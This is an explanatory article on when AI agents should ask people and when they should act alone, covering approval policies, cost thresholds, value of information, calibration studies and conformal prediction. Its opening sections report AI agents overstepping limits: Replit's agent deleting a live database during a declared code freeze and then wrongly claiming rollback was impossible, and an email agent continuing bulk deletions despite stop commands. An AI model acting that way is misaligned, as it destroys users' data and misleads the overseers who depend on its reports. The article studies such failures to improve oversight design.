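# Scheduling and Routing Human Attention: When Automated Systems Should Ask People and When They Should Proceed Alone

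## What it means to route human attention

Many automated systems can hand a question to a person. A program that reads skin images passes some of them to a dermatologist, a content filter flags posts for a moderator, and a coding agent (a language model that edits files and runs commands to reach a goal) stops to ask whether it may delete a folder. Each of these is a request, and a routing policy is the rule that decides which cases go to a person, to which person, in what order and when. Because people can answer only so many requests in a day, there is always some routing policy, even if nobody wrote it down. Psychologists and engineers studied the problem in aircraft and control rooms in the mid-twentieth century. Computer scientists later encountered it in classifiers, and ordinary users now face it with AI agents that work for hours at a time.

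A policy can ask too seldom or too often, and coding agents have supplied examples of both.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing may change the live system, and had told the agent not to proceed without approval. The agent deleted the live database anyway. SaaStr put the loss at 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles, and counted eleven warnings in capital letters that had not stopped the agent from changing code. When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent replied that a rollback could not work, but it did, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

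Lemkin's routing policy clearly required the agent to ask before any change, but the policy existed only as text in a conversation. As SaaStr noted, nothing in Replit's architecture could enforce a freeze. The app also used a single database for testing and for live customers, which Lemkin had not realised. The agent never asked about the deletion, and no mechanism outside the agent stopped it from going ahead without asking. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive then announced separate databases for development and live use, better rollback and a mode in which the agent only plans. None of these makes the agent ask more often, but separate databases put the live data out of its reach and rollback makes mistakes easier to undo.

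The opposite failure is asking too often. A developer works with an agent that asks before every command. The first sixty prompts are for harmless actions such as listing files or running a test. By the afternoon the developer is approving prompts without reading them, and would approve a deletion too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of such prompts but reject 39% of the plans they see. According to *Don’t Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), agents regularly do damage, so most frameworks prompt the user before acting, but the prompts stall the agent and tire the user until much of the benefit of having an agent is lost.

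### The two costs

A policy can make two mistakes about a single case. It can send a person a request that is not worth making, and the resulting delay, interruption and worn-out attention are called excessive friction. It can also let the system proceed alone and fail where a person would have prevented the error, which is called fragile autonomy.

| | A person would have prevented an error | A person would have changed nothing |
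|---|---|---|
| The system asks | Useful request | Needless request: excessive friction |
| The system proceeds | Missing request: fragile autonomy | Sound autonomy |

A policy has to estimate which column a case belongs to, because nobody knows for certain when the case arrives. With the same machine and the same person, asking less often therefore usually reduces friction but increases fragility. Users notice friction at every prompt but don't see fragility until something breaks, so those who adjust the settings by feel will tend to drift towards fewer requests. Fortune (2026) found this among some coders using Claude Code, which lets them set when and how often the agent checks back. They prefer it to decide more on its own, partly to save time.

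The table's left-hand column depends on what the actual person knows and how much energy they have when asked, not on an ideal reviewer. The developer who approves by reflex would have prevented nothing, and asking would still have delayed the system.

### Four decisions in one policy

In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Ian Foster (2026) treats the oversight of agents as the allocation of a scarce resource, human attention. One supervisor may be able to follow one agent in detail but cannot follow hundreds, so a person or system must choose which behaviour to review. Foster's escalation policies are criteria for when an agent should pause for human input. They balance the delay and the demand on human attention against the risk of irreversible or unwanted actions.

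That weighing settles whether to ask. A policy must also decide whom to ask, which request comes first and when to interrupt, and it can get any of these wrong while getting the others right. Suppose an engineer and a database administrator together look after twenty agents, and one agent is about to change the layout of a customer table. The change is risky, so a request is justified. If the request goes to the engineer, who does not know which reports depend on the table, the answer will be worth little. If it goes to the administrator, it may sit behind fifteen trivial questions while the agent waits. If it is moved to the front of the queue, it may still interrupt a delicate repair and cause an error there. Each of the three decisions has its own theory and experiments.

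They also constrain one another. With one agent and an idle supervisor, the order of requests hardly matters. With twenty agents, the review budget (the number of requests the available people can answer in a given time) runs short, and a question worth answering in the morning may not be worth answering in the afternoon if a more serious one is waiting.

A designer first has to choose the unit that the person judges. Kida Chung-Ta Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, argues that most tools seek consent at the wrong level. Users describe a task in ordinary language, but the tool asks them to approve single operations, and harm builds up over the whole sequence. A person can judge every step correctly without foreseeing the result, and a log of forty-seven approvals might not show where they lead. Replit is an imperfect example because the agent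 there did not seek consent at all. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends setting written limits in advance on what an agent may do without approval, so that users can save their attention for decisions that need human judgement. When an agent does ask, the same paper suggests offering alternatives to choose between instead of one recommendation to accept or reject.

### In the loop and on the loop

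A person is in the loop when an action waits for their approval, and on the loop when the action goes ahead unless they step in. If the person doesn't respond, perhaps because they are at lunch, the agent waits in the first case and carries on in the second.

Newer scales for AI agents include the same boundary. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) describes five levels, proposed by Feng and colleagues, that classify an agent by its user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, or observer. An approver is a human in the loop, while an observer is a human on the loop. Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy, meaning how far the agent is designed to run without the user, from agency, which in practice depends on the tools it can use. An agent with few tools and no supervision has high autonomy and low agency. In these terms, Replit reduced its agent's agency without changing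 its autonomy when it separated the databases, which is often an easier fix than adding another prompt.

People can oversee a system only if they can see what it is doing, understand it and stop it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, lists adequate knowledge of the system and sufficient observation of it among the components of effective oversight. Some products make this difficult. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, found 5 in which users cannot easily intervene between sending a query and getting the result, and 12 that offer no usage monitoring or only notify users when they hit a limit. Huang describes a Meta researcher whose email agent began deleting messages in bulk. The stop commands she sent from her phone had no effect, and she had to terminate the agent by hand.

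A person who is watching an automated system and can stop it may still fail to prevent damage. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Alexey Grigorev describes losing the live systems of an online course platform in February 2026, along with two and a half years of student work. He was using Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud servers and records what exists in a state file. On a new computer without that file, the agent created duplicates of servers that were already running. Grigorev told it to remove only the duplicates, and meanwhile fetched an archive containing the old state file. The agent unpacked the archive, so the state file now listed the live platform, and then proposed to delete everything listed there with one command. Grigorev did not stop the command, and the platform was deleted. Amazon's support staff recovered the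 data about a day later.

In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev said that the agent was running with its permission checks switched off, and that he saw the command, thought it sensible and let it run. He was on the loop, meaning that the command would run unless he stopped it. Rootly's summary calls this an approval, but strictly it was not one, because the agent did not ask for permission.

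A permission prompt probably would not have helped much, because Grigorev had considered the command and agreed with it. He did not know that the state file had changed. A system can ask for permission to take an action it has already chosen, or for information it needs in order to choose. If the agent had asked for information, such as whether the archive should replace the current record, Grigorev would have known the answer, and he would have learned from the question what was about to happen.

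An agent asks for permission when it needs the authority to act, and for information when it needs to know something about what the user wants or knows. Foster points out that an agent may be able to delete a database without having the authority to do so for every goal. Approving a command does not give the agent the information it lacks. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that people cared about whether an action matched what they had wanted and whether they could undo it, as well as whether it was allowed. The study recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for. Requests for information are also common in practice. A study that Anthropic published in February 2026, reposted in CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community*, found that on the most complex work, Claude Code paused to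 clear up a question more than twice as often as users interrupted it.

### Two research traditions

Human factors, the study of how people work with machines, began with the question of which tasks to give to each. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air navigation and traffic control that listed what each does better. People were better at noticing faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, reasoning from particular cases and exercising judgement. Machines were faster and stronger, and better at repetition, computation and doing many things at once. A designer could use the list to assign each task to a person or a machine.

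The list treats each task as belonging wholly to one side. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), replaced this division with a scale of ten levels of automation, from a person who does everything to a computer that acts and ignores the person. In the commonly cited form of the scale, the boundary between in and on the loop falls between levels five and six. At level five the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level six it gives the person a limited time to veto and then acts. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), added that one system can have different levels of automation for four stages of its work: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. For example, a system might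 gather and analyse data alone but leave every decision to a person.

The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) reviews experiments that varied the level of automation in simulated tasks and measured the effects on people. The central problem is that people who monitor automation fall "out of the loop". They lose track of the situation because they watch poorly, get little feedback from the system and have less to do. In what researchers call the lumberjack effect, more automation improves performance while all goes well, but it also makes people more dependent on the automation and may worsen performance when it fails. Intermediate levels of automation keep people somewhat better informed than full automation, but generally not enough to make up the deficit. Putting a person "on the loop" to supervise is therefore not enough by itself, because people watching a system most easily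 miss rare and unexpected events.

Critics cited by the National Academies call the scales unscientific, tied to a fixed division of labour and too ready to treat people and machines as interchangeable. David Kaber and Mica Endsley reply that the levels give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning, allow systematic tests of their effects on people, and can change while a system runs. For routing, the scales are most useful as a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine share a kind of task, but they do not by themselves identify the cases in which the machine should ask the person.

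Research on human-AI teaming extends this tradition to machines that learn and take initiative. *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) defines human-AI teaming as people and intelligent agents coordinating their actions towards shared goals, and builds on a theory of how team members maintain a shared understanding of their situation.

Human-in-the-loop machine learning starts from the model and uses people to label training data, correct outputs and decide cases that the model should not decide. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024) sorts the methods into three families. In human oversight, the machine predicts and a person accepts or rejects the prediction. In learning to abstain, a rule assigns each case either to the machine or to a person, who then decides it alone. In learning together, the machine shows its reasoning and the person corrects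 it, for as many rounds as the person wants. The survey selected 100 papers on learning to abstain (37 on rejecting cases and 63 on deferring them to someone else) and 15 on learning together.

The survey's mathematics shows what this tradition takes as given. It models the person as a function

*h* : *X* × *Z* → *Y*<sub>H</sub>

where *X* is the space of inputs, *Z* stands for the person's expertise and *Y*<sub>H</sub> for the answers the person can give. A loss function scores those answers, so the person may well be wrong. But *h* has no argument for the hour, for the number of cases already answered or for the task that the request interrupted. Given the same case and the same expertise, the same answer comes out. The learning algorithm improves the machine around a person who stays put. Learning together loosens the assumption somewhat, because the person can come to understand the machine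 better, but it is also the family with the fewest papers.

Human factors researchers make the reverse assumption. In their experiments, they set an automated system's behaviour and measure how it affects the awareness, workload and performance of the people using it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) adds that the classic work on supervisory control, in which a person oversees a largely automatic process, concerned trained operators of fixed-function automation rather than ordinary users who delegate open-ended tasks in everyday language.

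A routing policy for present-day systems can't assume that either the machine or the reviewer stays the same. The machine changes with every new model, and the practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* reported watching an agent more or less closely depending on how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, how much time they had and how tired they were. A deferral rule fitted to a rested reviewer's answers will therefore send too many cases to a tired reviewer.

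## When a question is worth its cost

Suppose an agent is about to take an action that has a chance *p* of doing harm, and the harm would cost *H*. The agent can act at once, or it can first make a request that costs *c* in somebody's time and attention. Assume for now a perfect reviewer, who stops every harmful action and lets every harmless one through. Asking then costs *c* whatever happens, while going ahead costs *pH* on average. Asking is cheaper when

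*pH* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c*/*H*.

Under a threshold rule, the agent asks a person when the estimated chance or severity of an error passes a set level. In the simplest version, if one harm is as bad as a hundred requests, the agent should ask whenever the chance of harm is above 1%.

Take an agent that performs 1,000 actions a day, with *H* = 200 and *c* = 2.

| Actions a day | Chance of harm in each | Expected cost of proceeding | Cost of asking |
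|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0.1% | 180 | 1,800 |
| 90 | 2% | 360 | 180 |
| 10 | 20% | 400 | 20 |
| 1,000 | | 940 | 2,000 |

Never asking costs 940 a day and always asking costs 2,000, so asking about every action is worse here than never asking, even if the reviewer never errs. An agent that asks only above the threshold *c*/*H*, which is 1%, makes 100 requests. These cost 200, and the actions it takes alone cost another 180, for a total of 380.

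Most of the saving comes from the ten riskiest requests, which save 38 each on average. The ninety in the middle save only 2 each. The remaining 180 comes from harms the agent causes without having asked, nearly one a day. Anyone who investigates one of these accidents will find that the agent did not ask, even though not asking was the right decision by this arithmetic.

*H* also varies by action. If a rollback cuts the cost of a mistake from 200 to 20, the threshold rises to 10% and the agent should ask about only the ten riskiest actions. If a mistake would cost 20,000, the threshold falls to 0.01% and the agent should ask about all thousand. A single probability threshold for every action is therefore a poor policy, but current agents don't seem to adjust much for the stakes. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five configurations of OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex on 69 families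 of server-administration tasks, varying how clear the instruction was and how much damage the action could do. Cues about the possible damage had only a weak effect on whether the agents overstepped.

### Chow's rule for classifiers

The same argument is older in pattern recognition, where C. K. Chow set it out in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). A classifier gives each possible class a probability and normally answers with the most probable one. Call that highest probability *m*. Let a wrong answer cost 1, a right answer 0, and abstaining *d*. Answering costs 1 − *m* on average, so the classifier should abstain when

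*m* < 1 − *d*.

This is the earlier inequality with 1 − *m* in place of *p*, 1 in place of *H* and *d* in place of *c*. With *d* = 0.1, a program should pass a handwritten digit to a person if its most likely reading, say a 7, has probability 0.85, and should answer if that probability is 0.95. With ten possible digits, the highest probability is always at least 0.1, so the program should never abstain if *d* is above 0.9.

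Chow's rule rejects the fewest cases possible for any given error rate. Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rate. If someone lowers *d* slightly, the classifier rejects a few more cases, each with an error probability of about *d*. An operator can therefore record how many cases the classifier rejects at each value of *d* and add up its errors without checking any answers. Both results require correct probabilities, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule is no longer optimal when the estimates contain errors.

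### Doing nothing, asking or acting

Both rules compare asking with going ahead, but a program that acts on its own initiative can also do nothing. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research analysed this case in a 1999 paper on mixed-initiative interfaces, where either the person or the program may take the next step. The paper's example is a program that reads an email and may set up a calendar appointment. A patent that Horvitz filed in April 1999 distinguishes acting automatically from suggesting an action and waiting for the user's approval.

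Let *g* be the probability that the user has the goal in question, here wanting the appointment. A high *g* speaks for acting, whereas a high *p* spoke against it. Knowt's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a set of study notes on the paper, gives Horvitz's four utilities on a scale from 0 to 1. They cover acting (*A*) and not acting (¬*A*), each with the goal present (*G*) or absent (¬*G*):

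EU(act) = *g* · *u*(*A*, *G*) + (1 − *g*) · *u*(*A*, ¬*G*)

EU(do nothing) = *g* · *u*(¬*A*, *G*) + (1 − *g*) · *u*(¬*A*, ¬*G*)

The program acts when *g* is above the point where the two are equal. Horvitz added dialogue as another option with its own utilities, which splits the threshold into two. The example below uses invented numbers to show how.

| | User wants the appointment | User does not want it |
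|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Doing nothing still has a value of 0.5 when the user wants the appointment, because the user can make it by hand. If the program can't ask, it should act when *g* is greater than 1 − 0.5*g*, or above about 67%. If it can ask, doing nothing is best below 20%, acting is best above 90%, and asking is best in between.

At 67%, acting and doing nothing are each worth 0.67. If the interruption is so irritating that asking is worth less than 0.67, the two thresholds cross and the program should never ask, however unsure it is. The analysis also adds an upper limit to the cost threshold. An agent that loses little by dropping an action should drop an almost certainly harmful one without asking, because asking would waste a request.

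### What the answer would change

Unlike a request for permission, which has two possible answers, a request for information may have many. Its worth depends on what the agent would do after each answer. Decision theorists in the 1960s called this worth the "value of information."

Let *b*(*θ*) be the probability the agent gives to the user wanting *θ*, and let *U*(*θ*, *a*) be the utility of action *a* in that case. The best the agent can do without asking is worth

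*V*(*b*) = max<sub>*a*</sub> Σ<sub>*θ*</sub> *b*(*θ*) *U*(*θ*, *a*).

After asking question *q* and hearing answer *y*, the agent revises its probabilities to *b<sub>y</sub>* and chooses again. It can't know in advance which answer will come, so it averages over them:

VoI(*q*) = Σ<sub>*y*</sub> *p*(*y*) *V*(*b<sub>y</sub>*) − *V*(*b*).

The question is worth asking when VoI(*q*) is greater than *c*.

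Suppose a user tells an agent to book a train to Edinburgh on Friday. One train is cheap but has two changes, and the other is direct but expensive. From earlier trips, the agent estimates a 70% chance that the user cares most about price and a 30% chance that comfort matters more. The right train is worth 10 to the user. The cheap train is worth nothing to a user who wanted comfort, and the direct train is worth 4 to a user who wanted to save money. Without asking, the agent does best to book the cheap train, which has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7, compared with 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.8 for the direct one. If it asks first, it can book the right train and get 10, so the question is worth 3. If the effort of answering is a loss of 1 to the user, the agent should ask.

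The agent also has no information about whether the user prefers a window or an aisle seat. The right seat adds 0.4, and a guess has an even chance of being right, so guessing is worth 0.2 on average. Asking would raise that to 0.4, a gain of 0.2, which is less than the cost of the question. The agent should therefore ask only about the train, even though it is more uncertain about the seat.

As long as the cheap train is the better guess, the value of asking about the train is 10 times the chance that the user wants comfort. This is the threshold rule with *H* = 10.

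Some methods score a question by how much uncertainty it removes. That measure alone would rank the seat question higher, at 1 bit of information against 0.88. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) uses such a measure because models without one tend to ask generic, safe questions. It partly avoids favoring questions like the seat one by also requiring the answer to help the agent use its tools.

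### Language models that price their own questions

The formula needs probabilities over everything a user might want, which nobody has. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gets them from a language model. The model assigns a probability to each possible goal and proposes a few questions, each with a fixed set of answers. For each question, it predicts how likely each answer is and re-estimates the goal probabilities given that answer. The agent asks the question with the highest value after subtracting *c*, and stops asking when no question's value exceeds *c*. The method needs no training or tuned threshold, but someone still has to supply the utilities and *c*.

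Dong and colleagues compared this agent with ones that asked nothing, asked a fixed number of questions, asked when unsure, or asked until their stated confidence passed a threshold. The tasks were guessing one of 100 animals (worth 1 point), diagnosing one of 15 diseases (worth 10 points), predicting which flight a user would prefer, and shopping from a request with details removed.

Two games show why the stakes matter in deciding how many questions to ask. Each question carried a penalty of 0.05. One agent asked questions until it was 90% confident, and the other stopped based on the value of information. In the animal-guessing game, both correctly identified an alpaca, but the confidence-based agent asked 17 questions and the value-of-information agent asked 8. In the medical diagnosis game, the confidence-based agent reached 90% after 9 questions and chose the wrong disease, while the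 value-of-information agent asked 13 and chose the right one.

Over whole sets of games the advantage depended on the price. These are the scores with Gemini 2.5 Flash on the combined animal and disease task, against the best of the tuned rivals at each price:

| Price of a question | Best rival | Value-of-information agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
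| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0 (asks nothing) | −0.96 |

In the last row, the agent did worse than one that never asks. An agent that asks only when the expected gain exceeds the penalty for asking should not, on average, do worse, so this one probably overestimated the value of the answers. Dong and colleagues found the models' probabilities reasonably accurate for animals and less so for diseases. The agent also fell short in one case where the penalty was low. With GPT-4.1 and a penalty of 0.01 per question, it scored 14.14, above the best confidence threshold (11.49) but below the longest fixed schedule (14.40), which allowed up to twenty questions a game. When the penalty is close to zero, working out which questions to ask gains little.

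Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, made the estimation easier by considering only tool calls. A tool call is a command with blanks to fill in, such as whom to phone and on which number. Their agent lists the calls the user might mean and scores each by multiplying the certainty of its blanks. A filled blank counts as 1, and an empty one with *n* possible values counts as 1/*n*. If the user says "call Alex" and the address book has two people of that name, each call scores one half. If only one of them has a work number and the user said "Alex from work", the agent doesn't need to ask. Each answer removes values from a blank, and a penalty grows each time the agent asks about the same blank.

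Suri and colleagues tested the agent with a simulated user on 716 tasks, including document editing, travel booking and stock trading. With GPT-4o, the agent got 59.7% of tool calls right on ambiguous requests and asked 1.39 questions per task, while the most accurate rival got 55.7% right and asked 2.56. The repetition penalty cut questions by 18% to 27% and changed accuracy by less than 3%. But the agent still asked 1.08 unnecessary questions per task when requests already contained all the information it needed.

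The method leaves out some inputs to the cost threshold. It treats a wrong stock trade and a wrong phone call as equally bad, and it applies no penalty to the first question about any blank. It also gives both Alexes the same probability, even if the user phones one of them every day.

In programming, the missing details are harder to list. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) gave coding agents versions of issues from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark that lacked important details. They split the work between two agents, one that edits the code and one that watches for missing information. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair resolved 69.4% of the issues, while a single agent that did both jobs resolved 61.2%. According to *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an article about the study, agents that could not ask questions resolved 54.8%, and agents with the complete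 instructions resolved 70.4%. The pair asked questions on 68.8% of the tasks, about three on each. With Kimi K2.6, the same arrangement asked on 87% of tasks, nearly nine questions each, and also resolved 69.4%.

Edwards and Schuster's method detects missing information but does not account for the burden of asking. The Claude pair asked about 210 questions per 100 issues and resolved 14.6 more issues than the silent agent, or one extra issue for every 14 questions. Asking is worthwhile at that rate if a resolved issue saves an hour and an answer takes a minute. Kimi needed about 760 questions per 100 issues to reach the same success rate.

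Questions may be worth less than this in ordinary use. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) made vague versions of the same benchmark by having GPT-4o cut detail, and this removed more than real users tend to leave out, especially code snippets and error messages. An agent gains more from asking when the details it needs have been deliberately removed.

### Looking before asking

An agent that lacks a fact can often find it without asking anyone. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) examined 19,022 steps in a benchmark that includes airline customer service and found that 89.1% of the missing information was in the environment, such as in a database the agent could query, while the user held the rest.

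Searching also has a cost, and each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) calculated when an agent should ask a person. In one of their examples, the answer is in the records with probability 0.6, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search succeeds with probability 0.30, the second with 0.21 and the third with 0.14, if the earlier ones failed. Each search costs 0.1, and each period of delay costs 1. If notifying the person costs 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once and keep searching while it waits. If notifying costs 3, it should ask after one failed search, and if it costs 8, after three.

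An agent that has other useful work to do should sometimes ask sooner, because it can work while it waits for the answer, whereas a search would take time away from the work. In another of Wang and colleagues' examples, adding one unit of such work raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75% under the optimal policy.

How often an agent asks questions is thus a poor measure of its judgement. *CLEAT* (2026), a method for training agents to ask clarifying questions, reports two figures for this reason. Its agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions, and chose correctly between asking and answering in 83.95% of all cases, vague and clear. Methods that asked at similar rates differed substantially on the second figure.

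### Where the premises give way

The threshold rule puts *H* and *c* on one scale, but *H* may be a lost database and *c* a minute of someone's concentration, and the two often fall on different people. Dong and colleagues chose a fixed penalty for each question, and describe modelling real mental effort as an open problem. Wang and colleagues use separate penalties for the notification, the answer and each period of delay. If the agent withdraws a question before anyone answers it, it avoids the answer penalty but still incurs the notification penalty.

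Every policy implies a conversion, so a designer can't avoid making one. A team that requires approval for actions with a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm is behaving as if one harm were at least as bad as a thousand approvals. The team may well believe that, but it should be aware of the comparison it is making. Averages can also mislead when the loss is enormous. A one-in-a-million chance of losing 200 million has the same expected cost as a certain loss of 200, but a company has good reason to ask anyway if losing 200 million would bankrupt it.

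The rule also treats each request as separate. In the worked example, each of the 900 safest actions falls well below the threshold. But suppose they all rest on one assumption, such as that the agent is connected to the test server. If this assumption has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and all 900 actions do harm when it is, the expected loss is still 180, but a single question costing 2 would remove all of it. An agent that judges the actions one by one would never ask that question. Requests also compete for the same person's attention, and Wang and colleagues prove that no priority score based on one task alone can always pick the right question to answer first.

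Finally, the reviewer may be wrong. If a reviewer stops only a share *r* of the harmful actions they see (the catch rate), a request prevents *rpH* of harm instead of *pH*, and the threshold rises to *c*/(*rH*). With a catch rate of 50%, the cost of the policy rises from 380 a day to 760. With a catch rate of 20%, it rises to 988, more than the 940 a day that never asking costs.

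## When the machine's confidence is misleading

The calculations so far assumed that the chance of harm *p* was known. In practice, the machine itself usually estimates *p*, so a threshold rule sends people only the cases that the machine already marks as doubtful. When the machine is confident but wrong, its estimate of *p* is low and nobody checks the case.

Poor calibration is one cause of misleading confidence. A system is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. If only 70% of them are right, a rule that accepts every answer at 90% lets through three times as many errors as its designer planned for.

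A system that is well calibrated on familiar inputs can still be overconfident on unfamiliar ones. A program that reads handwritten digits has ten possible answers, whose probabilities must add up to 1. If someone gives it the letter Z, it may assign nearly all the probability to 2, because 2 is the digit that looks most like a Z.

A machine can also misread an instruction and then correctly answer the wrong question. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra attempt 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Two of its answers worked only because the written problems left out conditions. In one, the wording allowed a quantity to be zero, which left the equation with no real content. Both answers were correct for the problems as written, and a proof checker accepted them, but they did not settle what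 mathematicians had meant to ask. A machine may have good reason to be confident in such an answer, so better calibration would not help.

### Calibration and ranking in current models

The model in this study chose the conjectures itself. It kept only those it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of resolving, and it gave a probability for each before starting. Khaitan and colleagues then removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, which left 87.

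| Stated chance of success | Problems | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0% |

The model's stated chances of success averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions. It found nine, or 10.3%. Solving nine open conjectures is a strong result, but anyone who had planned around the stated chances would have been badly misled. The way the problems were selected probably widened the gap, since a list of problems that look solvable will disproportionately include those whose difficulty the model underestimated.

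The model's ratings were more useful for ranking the problems than as literal probabilities. It solved 4 of the 17 problems that it rated at 75% or higher, and 5 of the other 70. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher rating about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

For routing, it matters more that the machine's confidence scores rank good cases above bad ones than that the scores are calibrated. An operator with a record of past outcomes can correct miscalibrated scores, for example by treating a stated 75% as about 18%. No such correction can separate good cases from bad ones that received the same score.

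Coding agents can be overconfident and also barely better than chance at telling their working patches from their failed ones. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 programming tasks to three models current in early 2026, then asked each model whether its own patches worked. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted 73% success and achieved 35%, Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% and achieved 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% and achieved 27%. Given one working and one failed patch, the models rated the working one higher only 51% to 58% of the time. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a standard statistical correction removed nearly all of the calibration error but did not change how the patches were ranked. If the model had assigned 35% to every patch, it would have been perfectly calibrated on these tasks, but a threshold rule would have sent either all of its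 patches to a person or none.

Kaddour and colleagues got better estimates by telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs instead of asking whether the patch was correct. The share of failed patches rated at least 70% likely to be correct fell from 72% to 45%. In one case, the agent rated a one-line fix at 85% in an ordinary review, but at 25% when told to look for bugs, because it found that a later step would drop the new field. With GPT-5.2-Codex, though, confidence fell by almost the same amount on good and bad patches, so the new prompt added no information. With the other two models it fell more on bad patches, although 100 tasks were too few to be sure of the difference. Agreement between models was also unreliable. When the three models judged tasks before any work began, they agreed on the outcome in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those agreements were correct.

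How much this matters for a threshold rule depends on the model. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had newer models answer questions about financial documents in a folder full of irrelevant ones. The following results come from applying a rule to Sánchez's figures that asks a person whenever stated confidence is below 90%.

| | GPT-5.6-sol | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
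| Answers with a stated confidence | 123 | 118 |
| Requests | 5 | 37 |
| Errors among the requests | 4 | 14 |
| Errors let through | 22 | 9 |

Fable 5 is far from perfect here, but when it reports low confidence, its answer is more likely to be wrong. GPT-5.6-sol was about as accurate overall but almost never reported low confidence. When Sánchez removed the irrelevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of 90% or above and got 17% of them wrong, so the rule would have triggered no requests. The exact counts are uncertain because the automatic grader marked some correct answers as wrong, but some high-confidence answers were still wrong under every scoring Sánchez tried.

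Some models are underconfident instead. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and scored them by the average squared gap between stated probability and outcome, so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, and a human volunteer scored 0.105. Guessing at random and stating 25% every time would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, so a system that consults people whenever the model's stated confidence falls below a threshold would consult them too often rather than miss errors.

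A model's accuracy is a poor guide to its calibration. On Scale Labs' leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard academic questions, the most accurate model answers 54.8% correctly with a calibration error of 39 points, while the next answers 46.5% correctly with an error of 20. An operator has to measure calibration on the model and tasks actually in use, and measure it again when either changes.

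An agent's confidence in each step is a poor guide to whether the whole run will succeed. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, states 95% confidence in each, and is right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, all ten steps are right in about 60% of runs. If the errors always fall in the same runs, the figure is 95%, and if no run has more than one error, it is 50%. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that calibrated confidence in each step does not guarantee calibrated confidence in the run. In tests of four models on runs of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averages over all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared late in the runs.

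Training may make an agent's confidence less misleading. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes training an agent's confidence on whether whole attempts succeeded. Reinforcement learning already records those outcomes, so no extra labeling is needed. After this training, a weak agent's confidence became a reliable early signal of failure.

### Conformal prediction and KnowNo

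Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns unreliable confidence scores into a rule with a known error rate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies it in a robot planner called KnowNo. In one example, a person tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. A language model writes four possible next steps, the planner adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each of the five options a probability.

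1. Collect past cases with known answers. Ren and colleagues used 400 scenarios and labelled the right step in each.
2. Score each case as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A high score means that the model had favoured something else.
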